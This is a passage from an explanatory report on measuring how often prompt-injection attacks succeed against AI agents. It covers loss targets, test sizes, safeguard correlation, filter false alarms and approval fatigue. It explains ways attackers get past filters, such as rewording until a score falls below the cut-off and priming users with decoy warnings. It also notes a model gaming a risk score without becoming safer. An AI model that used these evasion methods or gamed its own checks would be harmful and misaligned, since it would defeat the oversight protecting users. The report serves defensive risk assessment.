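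Language models also reduce the cost of tailoring an attack. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that criminals will no longer have to rely on attacks that work on the most people, because a model can adapt an attack to each user. They found that some of these attacks were still too expensive to use widely in May 2025, but expected the incentive to grow as models became cheaper. Paying a person to attack 386 victims would cost $2,800. An attacker who spent one cent per victim could reach 280,000 for the same amount.

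When many agents read the same source, attacking an extra victim may cost the attacker nothing. *Fake News, Real Crashes* estimates that one false news item can lead each trading agent that reads it to place about $16,000 of orders. The attacker can trade before the agents do and make about $10 from each. If the attack costs one cent and reaches one agent, it is profitable when it succeeds more than 1 time in 1,000. With 10,000 agents on the same feed, the break-even success rate falls to 1 in 10 million, and a successful item could trigger $160 million of orders.

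It therefore seems risky to assume that the economics that protected careless internet users will also protect agents. Those economics probably explain why attacks on agents are still fairly rare, but falling costs and shared models could change that faster than a developer can replace a weak agent.

### Reading, sending and paying

Averaging losses is reasonable when they are small, reversible and independent. A developer can then refund the victims, and the yearly total will stay fairly close to its expected value. Averaging is a poor basis for a target when a single loss is very large, can't be undone, or affects thousands of users at once, so those losses need a worst-case limit.

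An agent's abilities largely determine the type of loss it can cause. The table below compares three versions of the email assistant. Each faces 36,500 attacks a year, and the developer can accept an expected loss of $10,000 a year. The average-based target uses the typical damage, and the worst-case target uses the largest plausible damage and the limit of $1 per attempt. The damage figures are illustrative.

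| What the agent can do | Typical damage | Average-based target | Largest damage | Worst-case target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only read and summarise | $10 | 1 in 37 | $100 | 1 in 100 |
| Also send mail | $1,000 | 1 in 3,650 | $100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Also make payments | $10,000 | 1 in 36,500 | $1 million | 1 in 1 million |

The average is usually enough for the agent that only reads. A misleading summary wastes time, but the user can open the original message. This would change if people relied on the summaries for important decisions, such as which supplier to pay or which patient to treat first.

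An agent that sends mail needs the worst-case target, because nobody can recall a confidential file once a stranger has it. The agent can also forward the hostile text to other people's assistants, so the losses may not be independent.

If an agent makes payments, its developer could reasonably average over small card payments that the bank can reverse. A large, irreversible transfer needs the worst-case target, and even that may be too lenient. If 1 in 1 million attacks succeeds, 10,000 attempts carry a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The expected loss is only $10,000, but a small company might not survive losing $1 million. Cutting the chance to 0.1% would require an attack success rate of 1 in 10 million.

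The agent has to meet both the average-based target and the worst-case target, and which one is stricter can change. If ordinary attacks grew a hundredfold, all the average-based targets would become 100 times as strict, making them stricter than the worst-case ones.

Opus 5's rate in the coding test without safeguards was 0.56%, or about 1 in 180, which would meet both targets for reading but none of the others. Reducing the possible damage may be easier than making the model thousands of times more resistant. If the agent could pay out at most $500 in total before a person checked, the worst-case target for payments would loosen from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 500.

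## Can testing show that successful attacks are rare enough?

The email assistant's targets range from 1 in 37 if it only reads to 1 in 1 million if it makes payments. A developer can test an agent against the looser targets with a few hundred attacks. Showing that it meets the strictest target would take about 3 million attacks with no successes, and even that result would apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

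### Three divided by the number of attempts

Suppose an agent resists all n attacks in a test. If each attack has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

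p ≈ 3/n

If none of n test attacks succeeds, the rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper limit on the true success rate. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would record no successes. After 300 attacks with no success, the limit is 1%. The true rate could be far lower, but the test can't show whether it is.

The same rule gives the number of clean trials a developer needs, which is 3 divided by the target:

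| What the agent can do | Target | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only read and summarise | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Also send mail, average-based | 1 in 3,650 | 11,000 |
| Also send mail, worst-case | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Also make payments, worst-case | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

If one attack succeeds, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so meeting the target in the last row would take 4.7 million trials. The Gray Swan competition had about 272,000 attempts, or roughly 21,000 per model. Even if a model had resisted every attempt, the result would have shown only that its attack success rate was below 1 in 7,000.

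### What zero out of 1,290 means

In Anthropic's browser test, professional testers made 10 attempts at each of 129 scenarios, and none succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be 0.23%. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% would still block every attempt 28% of the time. Opus 4.8 with auto mode let one attack through, which gives a limit of 0.37%, so the test can't establish that Opus 5 is any safer in that mode.

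However, the 10 attempts at each scenario were not independent. They shared a task and an attacker's goal, and probably some ideas, so if the first failed, the others were more likely to fail too. A cautious reader can count each scenario as one trial, which gives a limit of 3/129, or 2.3%, on the share of scenarios in which a professional would succeed at least once in 10 attempts.

The limit per attempt lies between these two figures. Survey statisticians adjust for correlated observations by dividing their number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario. Without safeguards, the successful attacks on Opus 5 clustered in 11 scenarios, which implies a correlation of at least 0.35. If attempts are as strongly correlated with auto mode on, the 1,290 attempts are equivalent to at most about 310 independent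 ones, and the limit is about 1%.

Anthropic also recorded no successful attacks with thinking turned off, or against two other models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Those runs make the safeguards look more dependable, but they add little evidence about new scenarios because they reused the same 129.

### A million years of testing

Engineers who build aircraft computers faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

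In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing a similar requirement would take. A system with a 1 in 1 billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and test budgets rarely allow more than 10 copies.

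Fixing faults during the test doesn't shorten it much, because common faults show up first and later fixes remove faults that rarely caused trouble. Butler and Finelli studied a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini saw a similar slowdown in a military-style command and control system, where increasing the average time between failures from 289 to 1,054 units took almost 12 times as much testing.

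Agents are easier to test than aircraft software in one respect, because attacks arrive slowly enough that testers can run through them much faster than real time. Aircraft software may process 10 inputs a second, which leaves little room to speed up testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 16 days. The email assistant receives only 100 attacks a day, and its developer can run many copies. If a test takes one minute, 1,000 copies can complete 3 million tests in about two days.

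But the result applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is to run the software for a long time again. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. Developers also change an agent's tools and instructions between model releases, and any of these changes could make an attack that previously failed succeed.

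### A new wording can change the odds

Finding 3 million attacks that represent what real attackers will send is therefore harder than getting the computing time to run them. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a test predicts reliability in use only if its inputs are statistically representative of those in use. Testers of ordinary software can often get close to a representative set by sampling what users do. Attackers are harder to sample because they abandon methods that fail and copy those that work.

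A small change in wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without designing the paraphrases to trick the model being tested. Phi-4, a small model, gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in a million tries, but gave one 19% of the time when asked a paraphrase with essentially the same meaning.

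A tester who asked the original question 100,000 times would probably have seen no harmful answers. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 1 in 33,000, which is correct for that wording but more than 6,000 times too low for the paraphrase. These questions were typed directly to a model, but the same problem could arise with text hidden in an email. A developer who generates 3 million attacks by repeating or lightly editing a few hundred ideas therefore has much less evidence than 3 million independent attacks would provide.

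### How much work does a first success take?

Developers can instead measure how much effort skilled people need to find one attack that works. This lets testers change methods as they learn, as real attackers do. The rule of three also applies to hours of testing if successes would arrive at a steady rate. If testers spend 1,000 hours without success, the 95% upper limit is 3 successes per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. At $200 an hour, finding a working attack would cost at least $67,000 on average, although a lucky attacker could find one on the first day.

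The developer can compare that cost with what the attacker would earn. If each hijack brings in $500, the attacker needs 134 victims to recover $67,000. The cost would probably deter an attacker interested in a single mailbox, but it might not deter one who can send the same text to thousands of agents before the developer blocks it.

A bounty can provide similar evidence without anyone recording hours. If a company offers $50,000 for a working attack and no one collects it for a year, finding one was probably hard for the people who tried. The evidence is weak if few skilled people took part, or if criminals would pay more than the company. A paid bounty is easier to interpret because it proves that someone found an attack.

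Most of the published results discussed so far count attempts. This is useful for comparing models, but an attempt can take anything from copying a sentence to a week of work. The Gray Swan competition paid an average of less than $5 in prizes per successful attack, but that figure leaves out the value of the participants' time.

### Forecasting the best attack in a million

Measuring each attack's probability of success is more informative than recording only whether it worked once. Jones and colleagues based their forecasts on such probabilities. They converted each probability p to the score −ln(−ln p) because, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score falls in a roughly straight line as the score rises.

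If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs divides −ln p for the most dangerous input by about the same factor. Suppose the best attack in a typical set of 100 works 0.1% of the time, and the best in 1,000 works 1% of the time. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5, and the forecast continues like this:

| Number of attacks | −ln p for the best one | Its chance of success |
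|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |
| 1 million | 1.4 | 26% |

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries' scores, was too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which researchers can compute without generating thousands of answers. In a smaller test with full answers, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

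The method did worse on a set of real user prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply to a toxic prompt with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, it was about 60 times too low, even though it extrapolated only from 250 prompts to 2,050.

They explain that a forecast can fail badly if the test lacks a rare kind of input. In one of their experiments, users tried to make a model reveal a password, and 0.32% of the prompts contained text that a computer had optimised to do this. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a sample of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the 44 prompts therefore described only the ordinary ones. An agent's developer would face the same problem with a new attack technique.

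Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until its worst failures are easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst prompts less dangerous. They tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply.

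### Estimating failures too rare to see

Other researchers estimate very small probabilities directly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave random text to tiny language models and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They used about 4.3 billion runs to measure the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 billion. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, in which ordinary sampling would almost always find no case of the token being the top choice.

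Their most accurate methods used importance sampling. The tester chooses inputs likely to cause the failure, then gives each one less weight to correct for choosing it too often. Suppose the tester picks certain inputs 10,000 times as often as they would normally occur, and 1% of them cause a failure. Each failure counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the estimated rate is 1 in 1 million. Importance sampling requires finding some failures, which may be impossible if the dangerous inputs are well hidden.

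Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't require finding a failure. It splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs. The paper's alternative divides the path to a failure into stages and estimates the chance of getting from each stage to the next. Six stages with a 1 in 10 chance each would give an overall chance of 1 in 1 million. This staged method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted more, the recombination method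 did better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is probably the safer mistake for a developer deciding on a release. These tests used the same tiny models.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full answers from larger models. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the results to match the original model. Their estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a developer could use it more easily than an outside tester.

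Newer methods try to make testing more efficient still. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but repeatedly shift effort to partial answers that seem headed for failure. They report more efficient and reliable estimates on both small and large models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) is written with agents in mind, and notes that ordinary runs produce too few rare failures to train a model to recognise them easily.

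A developer could use such methods to learn that a certain hostile email hijacks an agent once in 50,000 readings, without running the agent on it 150,000 times. But someone still has to choose which emails to test, and better sampling doesn't ensure that they include the attack a criminal will invent next month.

### Two safeguards that miss the same attacks

Developers could try to avoid enormous tests by measuring safeguards separately and multiplying the results. If each of two safeguards misses 1% of attacks, the product is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Showing that directly would take 30,000 clean trials, while a few hundred could give a rough estimate for each safeguard. The general formula is:

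chance that both miss = chance that A misses × chance that B misses what A missed

The second term is 1% only if the misses are unrelated. Suppose an agent faces 10,000 attacks, of which 9,900 are ordinary and 100 are well disguised. Each safeguard misses 50 ordinary attacks and 50 disguised ones, so each misses 1% overall. Within each group, assume that the misses are independent:

| Type of attack | Number | Missed by each safeguard | Missed by both |
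|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 50 | 0.25 |
| Well disguised | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | About 25 |

Together, the two safeguards miss about 25 attacks instead of the one predicted by multiplying their miss rates. An attacker who learns the disguise and always uses it gets past both safeguards 25% of the time.

Engineers have long debated a similar idea in software, where separate teams write versions of the same program so that one version can cover for another's mistakes. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, see clear evidence that this makes a system somewhat more reliable than a single version. Butler and Finelli, however, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that the versions fail independently at the very low failure rates aircraft need.

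Anthropic designed auto mode's two layers, one for incoming text and one for outgoing actions, to "fail independently". That is a good reason to expect fewer attacks that both layers miss, but a request that looks like a normal part of the user's task could fool both.

Multiplying rates from the browser tests gives a much lower figure than direct testing can support. Without safeguards, about 406 of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, and with auto mode only one did. If auto mode stops the same share of attacks on Opus 5, their success rate would fall from 3.70% to about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000. The direct test supports a limit of 0.23% at best. The estimate could be too low, because the attacks that fool Opus 5 may be unusually subtle and therefore more likely to get past the safeguards.

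The coding results give mixed evidence on this. Probes cut the attack success rate by about 70% for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 with thinking on, as multiplication would predict. For Mythos 5, the rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, whereas a 70% cut would have brought it to about 0.13%. Chance may explain some of the difference, because each Mythos 5 run had fewer than 40 successful attacks and attacks tend to cluster. But a developer who had measured the probes on Opus 4.8 and assumed the same benefit for Mythos 5 would have underestimated the risk by a factor of three.

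Multiplying safeguards' failure rates is easier to defend when one safeguard doesn't interpret the attacker's text. If ordinary software blocks every payment above $500 until a person approves it, a cleverly worded email can't change the limit, though it might still persuade the person to approve the payment.

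## How well can a filter work when almost everything it sees is harmless?

Many developers put a filter between an agent and the material it reads, to catch hostile items before the agent can obey them. A filter's false alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its miss rate is the share of hostile items it lets through. Because hostile items are rare, a filter with low rates of both can still raise more than 100 false alarms for every attack it catches.

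### One real alarm in 127

Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact hostile. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, gives it as:

precision = (base rate × catch rate) / (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

The catch rate is 1 minus the miss rate.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. He calls the mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is the base-rate fallacy.

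Axelsson imagined a small network that writes 1 million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting 10 records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. A detector that caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged 1 harmless record in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, its precision would still be 58%. But if it wrongly flagged 1 harmless record in 1,000, its precision would fall to 2% even if it caught every intrusion. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. He had to guess the base rate, but his conclusion holds whenever attacks are this rare.

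On the web, where Khodayari and colleagues found about 8 hostile pages per million, a filter that catches 99% of them would do as follows:

| False alarm rate | Real alarms per million pages | False alarms per million pages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 0.0008% | 8 | 8 | 50% |

The false alarm rate has to be about 8 in a million for a flagged page to have an even chance of being hostile. Catching the last 1% of attacks would add less than one real alarm per 10 million pages.

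A filter with low precision can still be useful. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the filter removes 99% of hostile pages, so the agent encounters one in every 12.5 million pages instead of one in 125,000. Whether this reduction is worth 1,000 false alarms depends on how much harm each one does.

A detector can score well on a balanced test set and still be wrong about most of its flags when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1 in a test where about half the items were attacks. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with catch rate. If 1 item in 10 were an attack, 89% of the detector's flags would be correct. If 1 in 1,000 were, only 7% would be. At the web's base rate of attacks, about 1 flag in 1,700 would be correct.

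### Tutorials that look like attacks

When Google scanned the web for common attack phrases, most of the matches were false alarms, and many came from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 43% of their matches in the Common Crawl archive.

Counted by page, the search's precision was 48%, and it flagged about 9 in every million harmless pages. That false alarm rate is close to the measured base rate, so Bayes' theorem gives a precision near one half. A phrase search can have such a low false alarm rate because few harmless pages contain the phrases, but it misses any attack that uses other words.

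A deployed filter did worse in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project with the AI search company Perplexity. The researchers started with pages that a working browser agent had read over about a year. They took all of the roughly 603,000 pages that the agent's own classifier had flagged, plus a sample of pages that contained suspicious phrases, which left about 1.09 million after they removed duplicates. Three language models each judged every page twice, and the researchers kept the pages judged to be injections in at least four of the six votes.

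Only 58,036 pages (5.3%) passed. Even if the classifier had flagged all of them, only about 11% of its flags would have been correct. The judges may have rejected some real injections, so the true figure could be higher. Chen and colleagues don't report how many pages the agent read in total, so their count doesn't give a base rate.

### When is a flag worth its cost?

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma that low precision creates. Acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless. A developer can resolve this by comparing the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a missed attack.

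Most filters give each item a score. The evidence ratio measures how much more often hostile items get that score than harmless ones do. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem is:

odds that the item is hostile = (hostile share / harmless share) × evidence ratio

Flagging an item makes sense when doing nothing has the higher expected cost:

chance it is hostile × cost of a miss > chance it is harmless × cost of a false alarm

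Dividing one chance by the other gives the odds, so the rule becomes:

evidence ratio > (harmless share / hostile share) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

On the web, the harmless share divided by the hostile share is about 125,000. The cost of a miss is the damage that a flag would have prevented. Suppose an agent obeys 1% of the hostile pages it reads and a hijack costs $10,000, so an average miss costs $100. The right cut-off then depends on what a flag does, as these illustrative costs show:

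| What the flag does | Cost of a false alarm | Evidence ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Block the page and stop the task | $5 | 6,250 |
| Ask the user | $0.50 | 625 |
| Strip out the suspicious text | $0.10 | 125 |
| Withhold permission to send or pay | $0.01 | 12.5 |

A filter that flags 99% of hostile pages and 0.1% of harmless ones has an evidence ratio of 990. Its flags would justify every response in the table except stopping the task. Withholding permission to make payments would disrupt few tasks, because most tasks that involve reading a web page don't require a payment. But a hostile page could still distort the agent's summary.

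The rule also means a more resistant agent needs stronger evidence before it acts on a flag. If the agent obeyed only 0.01% of hostile pages, an average miss would cost $1, and every ratio in the table would rise a hundredfold.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that uses a probe to find suspicious text in files and web pages, then warns the agent to treat that text with caution. When a second filter flags an action, the system blocks it and tells the agent to find a safer way. The system stops and turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually causes only one retry, so more false alarms are acceptable than if each one ended the task.

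### How often current detectors get it wrong

Published error rates vary widely, partly because testers use different harmless items. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compared 15 detectors on the outputs of simulated tools, using AgentDojo and a set of customer service tasks called τ-bench. At their default settings, the detectors flagged between 0% and more than 90% of harmless outputs. One widely used detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30% in AgentDojo, which would have interrupted 69% of the tasks. Another, PIGuard, classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with full confidence.

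The study then set each detector's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of harmless items. Chen and colleagues instead used clean copies of real web pages in which a language model had replaced names and other private details. Anthropic tested auto mode's action filter on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' work, which makes its false alarm rate the most realistic of these. The table gives the results. Miss rates for the web page tests are calculated from the published accuracy on HTML pages.

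| Filter | Harmless items | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | Simulated tool outputs | Set to 1% | 18% AgentDojo, 0% τ-bench |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 | Simulated tool outputs | Set to 1% | 31% AgentDojo, 42% τ-bench |
| PIGuard | Simulated tool outputs | Set to 1% | 98% AgentDojo, 47% τ-bench |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rewritten web pages | 14% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rewritten web pages | 4% | About 20% |
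| BrowseSafe-Guard | Rewritten web pages | 1.4% | 2% |
| Auto mode's action filter | Real employee actions | 0.4% | 17% overreach, 6% data theft |

These rows can't be used to rank the filters, because the tests differ so much. BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage, since Chen and colleagues trained it on other pages from the collection used to test it. That collection also started with pages that had raised suspicion, which may be harder to judge than ordinary ones. Auto mode's 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 6% comes from 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

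Results from a single test can be misleading, as PIGuard shows. On BIPIA, an older set of emails, tables and code, it caught 95% of injections, more than any other detector in the comparison, with a 1% false alarm rate. But its training data had included 1,116 BIPIA items, and it caught only 2% of injections in AgentDojo. False alarm rates were more consistent, since detectors that flagged many harmless outputs in AgentDojo tended to do so in τ-bench too. But a detector's false alarm rate on ordinary prose didn't predict its rate on these two benchmarks. ProtectAI v2, for example, flagged only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of educational web pages.

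Harmless text about security is particularly hard for filters to classify. Shire and Kim's best detector flagged 31% of harmless security prompts taken from public collections. They chose these prompts to be hard, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary traffic. Adding 419 harmless examples to the training data cut false alarms on similar hand-written prompts from 48% to 0.1%, but left the rate on the public prompts at 31%. Testing only on the hand-written prompts would have missed the remaining false alarms.

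A false alarm rate also depends on how much text counts as one item. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of detectors for web agents, reports a false alarm rate of 2.48% per segment of text for one combination of detectors. Pages in one of its collections averaged 6.7 segments. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one on a page of that length is 1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.7, or about 15.5%. Likewise, an agent that reads 50 pages per task would hit at least one false alarm in about 5% of tasks, even at a rate of 0.1% per page.

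None of these tests can show that a filter has a false alarm rate near 8 in a million. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 harmless outputs in the two simulated tests, but by the rule of three its true rate could still be 0.16%, or 200 times too high. Showing a rate of 8 in a million would take 375,000 harmless items without a false alarm. *PVDetector* (2026) follows common practice in setting its cut-off on just 100 generated harmless queries, with a target false alarm rate of 1%. If one of the 100 sets off the filter, the true rate could be as high as 4.7%.

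Developers of working agents can measure a filter's false alarms much more easily than its misses. Nearly everything their agents read is harmless, so they can run the filter on a few hundred thousand ordinary items and check whatever it flags.

### Using a second filter on the first one's alarms

Developers can reduce false alarms by filtering in stages. A first filter that uses little compute examines everything, and a slower, more thorough one examines only what the first flags. The second filter's flags are more likely to be correct because hostile inputs make up a larger share of what it examines.

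Suppose the first filter catches 99% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A language model and then a person check its alarms, and each keeps 95% of the hostile pages and 1% of the harmless ones:

| Stage | Pages examined | Hostile pages kept | Harmless pages kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 1,000,000 | 7.9 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| Language model | 10,008 | 7.5 | 100 | 7% |
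| Person | 108 | 7.1 | 1 | 88% |

About 1 in 14 of the pages the person sees is hostile, compared with 1 in 125,000 at the start. However, the three stages together miss 11% of attacks, compared with 1% for the first filter alone. The calculation also assumes that the stages make unrelated mistakes, but a security tutorial that quotes an attack could easily fool both the first filter and the language model.

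Google used these three types of check in its web scan, where nobody was waiting for an answer. An agent can't pause for hours while a person reads a page, and users may not want a stranger to read their email. Deployed agents therefore need automatic stages.

Auto mode's action filter has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about whatever the first has blocked. On Anthropic's 10,000 real actions, the first stage had a false alarm rate of 8.5%, or about 850 actions. The second cleared all but about 40 of these, cutting the rate to 0.4%. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% for overreach and from 1.8% to 5.7% for data theft. The combined filter's evidence ratio for overreach is about 200, compared with 11 for the first stage alone.

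Filtering in stages also saves money. Chen and colleagues put the cost of BrowseSafe-Guard at $0.18 per 1,000 pages, and that of large commercial models at $19 to $181. Checking 1 million pages with the cheapest large model would cost about $19,000. If BrowseSafe-Guard checked them first and passed only the 1.4% it flagged to that model, the total would be about $440.

The second stage can use the same model as the agent. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models both as detectors and as agents on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, that model had flagged the page when asked only to look for injections. A separate check would have caught most of these attacks, but many of the models also flagged a large share of harmless pages.

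### People approve what they are used to approving

People stop paying attention to warnings that are nearly always wrong, so asking the user about doubtful items is less safe than it looks. Axelsson drew on research into operators of power stations and paper mills, and thought most people would lose all faith in a detector if half its alarms were false. Airport screeners who rarely see a weapon face a related problem.

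In the email example, each user receives 100 messages a day, and 1 message in 100,000 is hostile. If a filter catches 99% of the hostile messages and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, a typical user gets a false warning every 10 days and a real one about every three years, so they will have dismissed about 100 false warnings before the first real one.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command.

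Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Even so, these caveats probably don't account for such a large gap.

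Under the cost rule, asking users is much less worthwhile when they approve requests out of habit. If they stop only 13.6% of attacks, asking prevents $13.60 of damage per hostile page instead of $100, and the evidence ratio needed to justify asking rises from 625 to about 4,600. The example filter's ratio is 990, which would no longer be enough to justify interrupting users.

An attacker can also create the habit deliberately. Axelsson mentions the old advice to get past a burglar alarm during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. Someone targeting an email assistant could send harmless messages full of suspicious phrases, then send the real attack once the user has learned to click "approve".

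### Attackers rewrite until they pass

A false alarm rate measured on an agent's ordinary traffic should stay fairly accurate as long as that traffic doesn't change much. A miss rate is less dependable because attackers adapt, so a rate measured on old attacks is a lower limit on the rate for new ones.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) models this problem mathematically, treating filtering as a game. The attacker looks for the easiest set of changes that will get an item past the filter, and makes them if the gain outweighs the effort. Suppose the cut-off is an evidence ratio of 625 and a hostile email scores 4,000. If each change of wording halves the ratio, three changes bring it down to 500 and the email gets through.

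In this model, the defender works out the attacker's best changes in advance and builds a filter that allows for them. The filter treats items just below the old cut-off with more suspicion, because a disguised attack would end up there. In experiments with spam, this filter did much better than an ordinary one. But the defender has to know how hard each change is for the attacker, and language models have made rewriting very easy. Flagging more items near the cut-off can also bring back the false alarms that the cut-off was meant to avoid.

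Early intrusion detectors had the same weakness. Axelsson describes a large evaluation, funded by the US military, in which detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors.

Researchers have been slow to take this into account when testing prompt injection defences. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 37 papers on attacks and found that 14 used automated methods to search for effective text. Researchers still tested defences mainly against hand-written templates. When Chen and colleagues let an automated attacker revise injections from real websites, success rates against seven unfiltered agents rose from at most 4% to between 31% and 95%.

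Developers can adapt too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode's action filter and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that worked. Anthropic improved the filter, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

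The improvement seems real, since it carried over to unseen attacks. But the 7% comes from attacks that Apollo had prepared before the filter changed, and an attacker who practised on the new version could do better. A developer who relies on a filter's miss rate has to keep measuring it with attacks written against the current version.

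## How do email and card payments set limits on the abuse they accept?

Email providers and payment companies have accepted for decades that their filters miss some attacks, so they try to keep the total within limits. Gmail restricts senders who draw too many complaints, and European law lets a payment company skip a security check only while its fraud rate stays below a set level. Both limits depend on victims noticing the abuse. People usually notice a stolen card, but they may never learn that an agent has sent a copy of their mailbox to a stranger.

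### Checking the sender before the message

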